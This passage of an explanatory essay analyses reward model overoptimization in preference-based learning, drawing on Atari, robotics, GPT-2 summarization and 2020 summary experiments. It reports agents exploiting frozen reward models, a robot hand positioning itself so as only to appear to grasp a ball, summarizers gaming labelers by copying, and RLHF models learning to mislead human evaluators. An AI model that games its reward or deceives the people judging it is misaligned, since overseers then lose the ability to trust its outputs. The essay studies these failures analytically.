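Replacing the true reward *R* with the learned reward *r* changes this total by the sum of η^π(*s*, *a*) × (*r*(*s*, *a*) − *R*(*s*, *a*)). Suppose the average size of the error is small over the labeled clips. If no situation occurs more than *k* times as often under the new policy as in the clips, the average size of the error under that policy is at most *k* times as large. But if the policy reaches situations that never appeared in the clips, no finite *k* exists and the labels place no limit on the error.

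Pong is a likely case of a reward model failing because its training clips covered too little of the game. An untrained player misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so clips of its play contain little information about winning points. A reward model fitted to those clips might subtract a point for each miss and add nothing for a point won. An agent could then earn the maximum reward by keeping the ball in play forever.

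The true score stopped rising early but did not fall, so this outcome is not overoptimization in the strict sense. Sohl-Dickstein regarded it as the weaker effect. A game of Pong goes to 21 points, so the final score ranges from −21 to 21. An endless volley leaves it at 0, which is a large improvement for an agent that began by losing almost every point. Christiano and colleagues also reported only the true reward for each ablated version, so their curves do not show whether the predicted reward kept climbing.

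The ablation is better evidence about the cause. If narrow overfitting had been the whole problem, the two versions should have performed about equally, because a label on an old clip would have helped as much as a label on a new one. Christiano and colleagues had also guarded against overfitting by regularizing the reward model to limit its held-out loss and by averaging an ensemble of three models, each fitted to a different resample of the comparisons. Faulty labels cannot explain the result either, because the oracle's labels were all correct.

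The labels differed in more than timing. Where points are rare, two clips of random play will often both contain none, and the oracle can only call them equal. Later labels may have helped partly because each carried more information about the reward. This explanation still concerns which situations the labels covered, so it favours distribution shift over narrow overfitting. Christiano and colleagues had prepared for such a shift in their normal method, which on Atari trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels would have enough weight.

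### Freezing a reward model that had worked

A referee for NeurIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, asked in a published report how closely the learned reward matched the true one. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) investigated this on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated an expert's recorded play, then trained on a reward learned from comparisons. The fullest schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and the rest spread over 50 million steps of play. A synthetic oracle supplied the labels in most experiments.

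Even with live labels, the reward model changed only between training rounds, and each of the 500 rounds lasted 100,000 steps. To test what happens without these updates, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent therefore had 500 times as long to find and exploit any mistake in the reward model.

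The new agent did not do significantly better than agents with live labels in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier by giving the agent the benefit of all the labels from its first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The plots for these three games show the predicted reward rising sharply while the game score plummets, which is overoptimization in the full sense, unlike the volleys in Pong.

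The results are strong evidence that narrow overfitting was not a sufficient cause. The reward model that misled the new agent came from the end of a run in which another agent had played well. Its parameters, its labels and any gap between its training and held-out loss were the same in both cases, so something about the new agent's behaviour must have mattered too.

Human error is not needed to explain the failure either. Each condition with human labelers had only one run, so a model from the "best" run must have been trained on the oracle's labels. An engineering fault in the learning algorithm is also unlikely, since the agents raised the predicted reward very successfully. The 2017 agents had used quite different algorithms, which adjusted the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action as the 2018 agents did.

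In the reports that NeurIPS (2018) published on the paper, one referee called the diverging curves "really problematic" and asked whether the final scores were still acceptable. The other two questioned how well a synthetic oracle can stand in for a person. That is a fair objection to the method's practical value, but the oracle makes the experiment more useful for finding the cause, because it excludes the sort of human mistake that produced a robot hand which only seemed to grasp its target.

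### How well the reward models fitted

Ibarz and colleagues argued that their reward models had fitted the data well. They compared the loss in each game with a lower bound that depends on the share of ties. When two clips are equally good, even the best prediction, 50%, has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

| Game | Training loss compared with the bound | New agent on the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
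| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Fairly close | Much worse than with live labels |
| Hero | 50% to 100% higher | Much worse than with live labels |
| Beamrider, Breakout | Fairly close | No comparable drop reported |
| Q*bert, Seaquest | 50% to 100% higher | No comparable drop reported |
| Enduro | More than four times as high | No comparable drop reported |

A reward model's poor fit did not predict exploitation. The Enduro reward model had the highest loss relative to its bound, yet its agents learned to play well. Ibarz and colleagues explained that the game awards points continuously, so the oracle often preferred one of two nearly identical clips. The reward model missed many of these small differences but learned the important events, such as crashes.

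The comparison with the bound is rough, though. Suppose 90% of the comparisons in a game with rare rewards are ties. The bound is then 0.62, and a reward model that has learned nothing and scores every clip the same has a loss of 0.69, only 11% higher. A loss close to the bound in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye is therefore weak evidence of a good fit.

In games with few ties, this measure can make a good fit look bad. Ibarz and colleagues kept the 95% cap on predictions used in 2017, so every comparison that is not a tie has a loss of at least 0.05. If 10% of comparisons are ties, the bound is 0.07, but the lowest achievable loss is about 0.12, or 67% higher. The reward model for Hero may have fitted its data about as well as its design allowed.

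These are also training losses, which would stay low if the model had memorized its labels. The experiment limited memorization with the same regularization scheme as in 2017, which by design leaves some gap between training and held-out loss. The experiment supports the claim that overfitting was not enough to cause the collapse, but not the stronger claim that there was no overfitting.

Ibarz and colleagues made a more direct check by plotting the learned reward against the true reward while a successful agent played. If the two agreed perfectly, up to a change of scale, all the points would lie on a straight line. With the oracle's labels, they generally agreed well, especially when summed over 1,000 steps instead of 25. But this agent had trained alongside the reward model, so the plots do not cover what a new agent might do.

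### Reward at the wrong moment

The difference between 25 and 1,000 steps suggests how the exploitation worked. Each clip lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, and a comparison depends only on the total reward in each clip, so it does not directly show which step earned the reward. Ibarz and colleagues thought this imprecise timing made the learned reward "hackable" in games where an agent can exploit it.

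In a game where opening a door earns 100 points, a reward model might spread those points over the ten steps before the door. In ordinary play, an agent that walks up to the door also opens it, so the total learned reward matches the true score. An agent that repeatedly walks up to the door and backs away collects the learned reward each time but earns no points in the game.

The same kind of error can also help. On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward was better shaped because it assigned positive values to all behaviour that high reward typically follows. An agent gets credit for promising steps before it has mastered the whole task. If that is right, early reward speeds up learning when the agent goes on to finish the task, but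 the agent can exploit it when it can repeat the early steps instead.

Of the four Goodhart mechanisms, this failure fits causal Goodhart at least as well as extremal Goodhart. Approaching the door correlates with opening it, but approaching it more often does not open it more often. The frozen reward models had arguably provided the AI example that Garrabrant lacked when he wrote his taxonomy. An engineer could describe the door failure without his theory, as the result of labeling too few clips of agents approaching the door and turning back.

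### Was it the frozen model or the new agent?

Ibarz and colleagues stopped collecting labels and switched to a new agent at the same time. They could have separated the effects of these changes by letting the original agent continue training against its own frozen reward model, or by training a new agent with the finished reward model while still updating that model with new labels. They reported neither test. If the original agent had continued to play well, the problem would have come less from the amount of optimization than from the different path the new agent took in training.

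McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested more systematically how new agents perform when trained on frozen rewards. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and varied how long the original agent trained between batches of labels, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. Original agents that trained longer between batches performed better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward models performed worse.

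In an example run with the longest training, most of the labeled clips had high true rewards, while the shortest training produced a better mix of good and bad behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suspected that the reward models had in effect overfitted to the high-reward region and so gave poor guidance to a new agent, whose early behaviour was far from that region. This would be distribution shift without extremal Goodhart, because the reward model would be unreliable for ordinary incompetent behaviour, before the new agent had optimized very far.

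That explanation only partly fits the 2018 results. It could explain a new agent that never learns to play, but the plotted agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye found behaviour with very high predicted reward, and their scores fell as they found it. McKinney and colleagues said it was unclear whether the two experiments involved precisely the same phenomenon. Training the original agent for longer also did no comparable harm in a small gridworld.

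A second gridworld suggests that averaging several reward models, which Ibarz and colleagues did not do, can reduce exploitation. The original agents there usually stayed in one of two rooms, so the labels barely covered the other room, and single reward models gave some of its cells spuriously high rewards. Many new agents ended up with almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models reduced the spurious rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original one. Ibarz and colleagues had used a single reward model because an ensemble did not improve their choice of clips and slowed training. An ensemble might have reduced the exploitation they saw, although the ensemble of three used in 2017 did not prevent agents with only early labels from failing.

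Freezing a learned reward doesn't always cause harm. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports that new agents trained on frozen rewards usually did slightly worse than the original agents at making a simulated two-legged robot walk, but sometimes did better with a four-legged robot. Performance also didn't collapse in six of the nine Atari games, although 50 million steps may have been too few to produce a collapse.

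The evidence from 2018 is also thin. Ibarz and colleagues ran each main experiment three times, but they froze only the best run's reward model and plotted one training run for each of the three games. Choosing the best of three itself creates a small optimizer's curse, since part of that run's success was probably luck that a new agent would not share. Luck could explain a moderately lower score, but not a predicted reward that rises sharply while the score collapses. More seriously, they froze only models trained on the full 6,800 labels. They also had agents with 1,133, 1,700 and 3,400 labels, and freezing those reward models would have shown whether more labels delay the decline.

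### The same failure with overfitting measured

Regularization in the early experiments limited the gap between training and held-out loss but did not close it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested what happens when there is almost no gap. They trained reward models on 52,326 error-free comparisons for three simulated robot tasks. They then trained one set of agents against the fixed reward models and another on the true reward.

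| Task | Accuracy on training comparisons | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 95.4% | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 98.7% | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 95.4% | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On the reaching task, the reward model was slightly more accurate on new comparisons than on its training data, yet the agent still failed nine times out of ten. The learned reward was 45.0 for the failing policy and 3.4 for the successful one, while their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6, so reinforcement learning had not broken down. The results average only three runs, but they confirm the prediction that a policy can fail badly without narrow overfitting of the reward model. The Atari experiments had only suggested this.

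The failing agent folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, high speed correlated slightly with high reward, and the reward model had learned a small positive effect of speed. Spinning took the speed far beyond anything in the data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already warned that common neural networks extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so an extreme input can produce an extreme reward. For example, if each unit of speed adds 0.1 to the reward, the effect is only 0.5 at a speed of 5 but 50 at a speed of 500. This failure closely resembles model insufficiency, the kind of extremal Goodhart in which an approximation works only near the data.

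It is also ordinary distribution shift, and Tien and colleagues described it that way. They measured the KL divergence between the situations in the training data and those the agent visited, and found that irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds made it much larger. Removing those inputs greatly improved the reaching agent. Penalizing the agent for leaving the training distribution made the problem worse, because the agent could exploit the penalty too.

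In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that a reward model with low error on its data can still lead to a policy far worse than the best one. They named distribution shift during optimization as the main source. They also proved that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees a good policy. The factor *k* helps explain how both can be true. If the data cover every situation at least occasionally, *k* is finite and enough accuracy will compensate for it, but an error of a few percent may still be far too large.

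### Distribution shift or extremal Goodhart

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains the decline in terms of the same occupancy distributions that Christiano and colleagues blamed. All the occupancy distributions a policy can have form a shape with flat faces. Optimization moves the policy through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which may at first raise the true reward too. Each time the policy reaches a face, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy.

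In this picture, optimization itself changes the occupancy distribution. When the new agent in Hero began to exploit the frozen reward model, it moved into situations that the labels did not cover, which is distribution shift. This was also extremal Goodhart, because the agent moved there in response to a high proxy, and the earlier relation between proxy and score no longer held. The experiments of 2017 and 2018 never varied one without the other, so they can't show which description is better. A fixed formula as the proxy would have removed the fitting error without removing the movement, but both experiments used only trained networks as proxies.

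The researchers closest to the work did not treat the failure as distribution shift alone. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists distribution shift separately from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits loopholes in its reward, and reprints one of the frozen-model plots under reward hacking. It gives adversarial inputs as one possible source of these loopholes. But it recommends live feedback for both problems, because new labels keep the reward model up to date with the agent's behaviour and let a person correct exploits.

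Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model. They likened live labeling to adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on the inputs that fool it. Once an exploit becomes common in the agent's play, clips of it reach the judge, who marks them as bad. Exploits still appeared briefly with live labels, especially noisy ones, with scores dropping while the predicted reward rose.

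Explanations based on distribution shift and adversarial examples both predict such a repair, and whether it makes the failure ordinary is a separate question. The narrower Goodhart theory also predicts that the decline should return under stronger optimization. Testing that would have required continuing to collect labels while using more capable agents or training longer between labels. The closest evidence is from HalfCheetah, where McKinney and colleagues trained the original agents for up to eight million steps with the same 2,000 comparisons, and the agents kept improving.

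## Mistakes in the human labels, 2017 and 2019

Live labels can correct an exploit only if the judge recognizes it, as the synthetic oracle in the Atari experiments always did. In two OpenAI projects, human judges preferred the wrong output.

### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp a ball. People judged its behaviour from video, and the hand learned to stop between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be holding it.

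The reward model may have predicted the judges' choices correctly here. If judges prefer clips in which the hand seems to hold the ball, a model that predicts their choices should score a fake grasp as highly as a real one. Held-out comparisons would not reveal the mistake, because the same judges label those too. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. It published an animation and a short description but no scores, so we know that the failure occurred but not how performance changed during training.

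To separate this failure from the earlier ones, write *V* for the designers' goal, *H* for the score that would best predict the labelers' choices, and *r* for the score the reward model learned. The total error is then

$$r - V = (r - H) + (H - V)$$

The first term is the difference between the reward model's scores and its labels, and the second is the difference between the labels and the goal. Overfitting, distribution shift and adversarial examples all fall under the first term. The synthetic oracle of 2018 and the simulated judge of 2022 both made the second term zero by design.

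When the labelers are human, we can find out which term is responsible by showing them the optimized outputs. If they dislike an output that the reward model scored highly, the reward model failed to predict their judgment. If they like it but the designers don't, the labels didn't reflect what the designers wanted.

### Training GPT-2 on human preferences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two were to continue a book excerpt, one in a positive, happy tone and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and to summarize news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Labelers from Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices using the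 Bradley-Terry formula extended to four options, and made only one pass through the labels to avoid overfitting.

The team compared one-off labeling, where people judged only the starting policy's outputs, with live labeling, where they kept judging new outputs as the policy trained. With live labeling, the team refitted the reward model 19 times. On the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and labelers liked the two versions about equally. On the summaries, with 60,000 comparisons, they preferred the live version for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. This is consistent with the 2017 ablations and again suggests distribution shift, although results varied considerably between training runs and repeating the runs with human labelers was expensive.

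On the style tasks, the KL penalty also helped define the task, because labelers judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. The team adjusted the penalty's weight, β, during training to target a divergence of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for description. For summaries, it fixed β at 0.03 on Reddit posts and 0.1 on news.

They also tried a sentiment task with no penalty, in which a classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the labelers. The policy wrote gibberish such as "easily easily easily!", and its average score was equivalent to a 99.97% probability of being positive. Human readers would not see this text as happy, so the fault was in the classifier.

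### Summaries that copied

The summarizers failed by copying text, which labelers liked. Summarizers trained with 60,000 live labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues called them "smart copiers" because they varied what they copied. The Reddit summarizer copied a post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a word like "hi". GPT-2 had also skipped such openings before any training on preferences, so the reward model may have learned only to favor copying.

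For each pair of methods below, three labelers compared summaries of 1,024 posts or articles, and the majority decided.

| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy preferred to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences preferred to the human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Trained policy preferred to the first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

The labelers thus rated the policy's summaries far above those written by people and slightly below those made by copying the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same pool of people who trained it, since a good result shows only that the policy fits their judgements. If those judgements are mistaken, the proxy score and the measured "true" score will rise together.

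The copying has two possible explanations. The first is that labelers followed their instructions, which told them to penalize invented information but not copying. Copying a sentence is the easiest way to avoid inventing anything. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that the copying policy was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 6 of each for the original GPT-2. If so, the policy did improve at something the designers wanted, and the fault was in the instructions.

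The second explanation is that labelers took a shortcut. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the same project, describes the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it", which lets labelers work very quickly. The researchers thought this would explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, which the researchers themselves found accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

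### Evidence for the shortcut

Agreement rates give some support to the second explanation. On four-way comparisons of Reddit summaries, where random choice gives 25%, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler 38%. If labelers had merely been careless, their random errors should have lowered their agreement with one another more than their agreement with the researchers. That happened on the sentiment task, where labelers agreed with one another 38% of the time and with researchers 44% of the time. On Reddit summaries, labelers seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not. But the margins of error are 2 and 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The test also used only summaries from the original GPT-2, which rarely copied, so it is weak evidence of how labelers treated copying.

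The preference for copied sentences over human-written summaries is weaker evidence of labeling mistakes than it looks. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that their own carefully trained labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. They examined 20 cases in which this preference was especially strong. In 13, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The news sites had probably written these summaries as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers' judgements were reasonable.

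Some of the Reddit summaries were poor too. Ziegler and colleagues printed one that reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler could have preferred three copied sentences to that without rushing. But Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did badly with their trained labelers on Reddit posts. This suggests that the 2019 labels were at fault there, although the later team had also filtered its posts for quality and restricted the length of the human summaries.

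The 2019 quality checks could easily have missed labelers taking a shortcut. Scale AI tested its workers with comparisons whose answers it already knew, all drawn from the original GPT-2. As the policy changed, these tests looked less like the real work, so a labeler could pass them while rushing through the copied summaries. Ziegler and colleagues admitted failing to detect the behaviour and blamed the speed that live labeling required.

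Stiennon and colleagues therefore collected labels in large batches, paid labelers by the hour, and gave them regular feedback. On two-way comparisons, where chance agreement is 50%, their labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Their larger policy also copied slightly less than the supervised model it started from, with 46% of its word pairs matching the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model.

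Better labels were probably not the only reason. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues also trained some policies starting from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. With the same pool of labelers, these policies copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news. The effect of faulty labels on a policy therefore depends partly on the model it starts from.

### Why more labels would not help

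A calculation shows why the usual remedies fail. Suppose careful labelers choose a copied summary over a good paraphrase 40% of the time, and labelers who use the shortcut always choose it. If a quarter of the labelers use the shortcut, the copied summary is chosen in 55% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores it about 0.2 points above the paraphrase, whereas with only careful labelers it would score about 0.4 points below.

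With 100 comparisons, the estimated win rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the reward model might get the right answer by luck. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, and the reward model will almost certainly prefer copying. A larger reward model would only predict the 55% win rate more accurately, and one that did not overfit would predict it as well on new posts as on the training posts. In the actual experiment, the policies trained on 60,000 labels copied the most.

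Asking several people about each comparison would not help either, because voting removes independent errors but strengthens shared ones. In this example, a majority vote of three increases the copied summary's win rate from 55% to 57%. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer from three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, which suggests that much of the remaining error in their labels was random.

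Effective remedies have to change what labelers see, as the white lines did, or how they judge, as the training and hourly pay of 2020 were meant to do. These are ordinary engineering measures, but a team will take them only after someone notices the labels are wrong. The copying was easy to notice because researchers could read the summaries.

### A reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues also reported a failure caused by a bug in their code, not by the labels or the reward model. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language. In effect, training minimized the reward model's score while still penalizing drift as usual.

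The labelers' instructions told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training, so they discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop a run, like the cord that stops a Toyota production line.

The flipped sign caused this failure, and correcting it removes the failure completely. The labels were right, and the reward model was good enough to identify the worst possible text. The failure resembles Goodhart's law because a policy trained on human preferences optimized successfully and produced what people had said they least wanted. The reward model's score, taken before the sign is flipped, would distinguish this bug from exploitation, because it should fall here and rise when a policy exploits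 the reward model. The quantity that the optimizer maximizes rises in both cases, so a smooth increase in it does not rule out a bug.

### Which Goodhart mechanism?

The robot hand and the copied summaries both fit the general claim that maximizing a proxy improves the goal less than maximizing the goal does, but so would any case where the labels had systematic mistakes. The reward model may have predicted the labelers' judgments correctly for everything the policy did, so neither case is evidence that a learned model fails in extreme regions.

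Manheim and Garrabrant use a narrower definition, in which optimization causes the statistical relation between goal and proxy to collapse. The copied summaries may not meet it. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. If that preference was a mistake, they were already making it on text that no optimizer had produced. This also counts against extremal Goodhart. The original GPT-2 already copied about 4% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 8% on news, so copying was not far outside its normal output.

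Causal Goodhart does not fit the copying well either, because best-of-*n* only selects among outputs and would choose copied summaries too. The closest match is what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, where the proxy depends on both the goal and another factor, in this case copying. They count this as regressional or extremal depending on how the other factor is distributed, so the match does not place the copying under a single one of the four mechanisms.

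The robot hand fits causal Goodhart better. A real grasp causes the appearance of a grasp, and the hand produced the appearance without the grasp. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. When an agent does it in response to an incentive, by changing a factor the designer had overlooked or assumed was constant, they call it a "normal cobra effect" and list it under adversarial Goodhart. Here the overlooked factor was the hand's position relative to the camera. The case therefore belongs to both categories, although nothing suggests that the hand had a goal beyond the reward.

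Even this classification assumes that looking like a grasp was a good sign of grasping before training. Suppose one random movement in 100 leaves the hand in front of the ball and one in 10,000 grasps it. Then 99% of apparent grasps are fake before training begins, so optimization didn't make appearance a poor sign of grasping.

Later evidence shows that optimization can make human judgement worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged the correctness of a language model's answers before and after RLHF. The error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering with a reward model made for that task, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. Policies trained on the intended reward misled people far less often when they were wrong. In such a case, the labels become less reliable as the policy optimizes, which meets the narrower definition.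 Testing the labelers on the starting policy's answers would underestimate how often they go wrong later.

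## Reddit summaries, 2020

Labelers liked the copied summaries of 2019, so those summaries could not show what happens when a reward model stops predicting what labelers prefer. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues deliberately optimized a summarizer until labelers disliked its summaries but the reward model still scored them highly. The true score came from people rather than from a program, as it had in the Atari experiments.

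This was a side experiment in a project that mostly succeeded. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter (1.3B) policy trained on human feedback 61% of the time. A supervised model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, reached 43%. The 6.7B policy trained on feedback reached about 70%.

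### Weakening the KL penalty

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a post about the project, calls the reward model "only a proxy" because it was trained on few comparisons, all from a narrow range of summaries. The researchers wanted to know how far they could optimize against it before its scores became useless. They trained a series of policies against one frozen reward model, changing only the strength of the KL penalty. Each point on the resulting curve is therefore a separate policy rather than a stage in a single training run.

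Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers' preference for them fell behind the reward model's prediction, and eventually it declined while the prediction kept rising. OpenAI found that the best summaries had a predicted reward at about the 99th percentile of the human-written reference summaries. Higher scores went with better summaries up to about that point, beyond which almost no human-written summaries had comparable scores.

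Stiennon and colleagues say that the reward model became "anti-correlated with human preferences". This describes a comparison between policies, in which those predicted to be preferred more were actually preferred less. It does not mean that the model would pick the worse of any two summaries. The reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on pairs written by the project's main feedback-trained policies, which a stronger penalty had kept closer to their starting point.

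The reward model in this experiment, rm3, was an early 1.3B version. The summaries in its training comparisons came from policies at most 3.2 nats from the starting policy, whereas the most heavily optimized policy was 250 nats away. A summary could have at most 48 tokens (words or word fragments), so 250 nats is at least 5.2 nats per token. Optimization had made each token about 180 times more likely, on a geometric average. Moving that far by best-of-*n* would require drawing at least 10¹⁰⁹ summaries for each post, so no labeler would have come across such text by sampling from the starting policy.

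That is a huge distribution shift, and Stiennon and colleagues explained the failure in similar terms, adding that the reward model had limited capacity. But as with the frozen Atari models, optimization caused the shift, so extremal Goodhart describes the case equally well. Fresh labels would have provided a better test. The team trained each new reward model on all the labels it had collected, which eventually included labels for summaries from three policies optimized against rm3, at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. But it did not report a second series of policies trained against a later reward model with progressively weaker penalties, so we don't know whether the new labels moved the peak. Even a later peak would have been hard to interpret, because the training settings and data cleaning had also changed.

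### Summaries at 250 nats

In the example OpenAI published, a 28-year-old man who surfs and snowboards asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", then says the delay is hurting him "academically" and ends with an obscene demand to change a "policy". The man had mentioned neither studies nor a policy, and the summary omits his question. Other samples from the same model have similar strings of question marks, odd misspellings and the complaint about a policy. Stiennon and colleagues called the samples long, poor and idiosyncratic but noted that they reflect the rough gist of the posts.

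An unstable training run is an unlikely cause, because the summaries stay on topic and a policy that had broken down would probably have lost the subject as well as the grammar. A bug in the reinforcement learning code is also unlikely, because Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers judged best-of-*n* summaries to be about as good as PPO summaries with the same average reward, although PPO had moved further in KL divergence. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) rebuilt the method from scratch and reproduced the way its benefits grow with model size. That replication supports the improvement more directly than the later decline.

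People rejected these summaries, so the reward model had failed to predict its own labelers' judgments. The labelers who judged the final summaries had also supplied the training labels. A commenter raised this concern in a forum discussion that shares the paper's title, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, and Ziegler and colleagues had the same concern about their own results. But the overlap strengthens the conclusion, because any advantage from it should have helped the heavily optimized policies too, and the labelers still rejected their summaries.

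### What "eventually overfits" can mean

One of the paper's figure captions says optimization "eventually overfits", and the caption above the strange samples describes a policy "overfit to" the reward model. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* uses almost the same phrase.

Overfitting in the narrow sense, where a reward model fits its training comparisons better than new ones, cannot by itself explain why some policies on the curve improved and others got worse. All the policies were trained against the same frozen reward model, so the gap between its training and held-out loss was the same for each of them. That gap may have affected where the decline began.

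The gap was probably small in any case. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models for a single pass through the data, which left little chance to memorize it. They also trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. If memorization had been a serious problem, the larger models should have done worse on new comparisons. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns ordinary summaries and a family of models that did not include rm3.

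The wording best fits a policy that adapted to the quirks of one reward model. But the researchers did not report scoring the gymnastics summary with a second reward model trained on different comparisons, so we can't tell whether the error was specific to rm3. The experiment therefore showed overfitting only in the loose sense, which describes the decline but doesn't explain it.

### The reward model on ordinary summaries

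The researchers tested their later reward models in several ways that did not involve optimization. In one test, the models judged summaries of news articles, although all their training comparisons came from Reddit. In another, labelers edited summaries slightly to improve them, and the reward models had to choose between the original and edited versions.

| Test | 6.7B reward model | People |
|---|---|---|
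| Agrees with labelers on news summaries | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Prefers the improved version of a summary | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Prefers the improved version when it is shorter | 62.6% | 76.4% |

The first two results look almost human. The news result is less impressive beside a much simpler rule, though. Always choosing the longer summary agrees with labelers 62.4% of the time, only four points less than the reward model. The 1.3B model did slightly worse than the larger one, at 64.8%. (The paper's main text gives 62.4% for it, but the full table assigns that number to length.)

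In a third test, which is harder to pass by counting words, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries, so that the person who did something became the person it happened to. The 6.7B model preferred the original 97.2% of the time and the 1.3B model 92.9%. Both had learned something about who did what from preferences, without role labels.

The bottom row of the table shows that the reward model missed improvements much more often than people did when those improvements made a summary shorter. As one would expect, the policies converged on the longest summaries allowed. Lambert calls length "Goodhart's favorite axis" because it is the surface feature that reward models most often favor and the easiest to over-optimize. Some of this preference was legitimate, since labelers also tended to like longer summaries. After the researchers controlled for length, labelers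 still preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, compared with 70% before.

Length bias can't explain the collapse, however. The 48-token limit capped how much a policy could gain from length, and labelers still liked policies that wrote summaries near that limit. Some other error must have driven the policy from there to 250 nats. None of the three tests would have found it, because they all used text written by people or lightly optimized models. They also tested the final reward models, which were trained on more and newer labels than rm3.

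### A formula with no training data

The most useful comparison in the paper involves no reward model. ROUGE is a family of formulas that researchers have long used to grade summaries automatically, by counting how much of the wording matches a human-written reference. In its simplest form, it is

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{\text{number of words shared with the reference}}{\text{number of words in the reference}}$$

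Other versions count pairs of words or the longest shared sequence, and many also penalize extra words. Suppose the reference is "My boss fired me after I reported him". The sentence "I fired my boss after he reported me" shares seven of its eight words and scores 0.88, even though it reverses the story. "I lost my job for reporting my manager" is a good paraphrase but scores only 0.25 because it shares just "I" and one "my".

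Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the 1.3B supervised model and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. They did the same with three reward models: the two final ones and an earlier 1.3B version trained on about three quarters as much data. Labelers then compared the selected summaries with the reference summaries. The labelers' preference for summaries selected by ROUGE appeared to peak with fewer samples per post than for any of the reward models, and at a much lower rate. With further optimization, according to the paper, the quality of the ROUGE selections fell much faster. The paper also cites earlier summarization research in which optimizing ROUGE had failed to improve quality consistently.

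ROUGE has no parameters to fit and no training comparisons to memorize, so it cannot overfit in the narrow sense. Overfitting of that kind therefore cannot explain why optimizing ROUGE eventually made summaries worse. A reinforcement learning bug could not have caused the decline either, because the researchers used best-of-*n*. This result supports the second of the specific claims that would favour Goodhart theory over its rivals, that the true score also falls when nobody fitted the proxy to labels.

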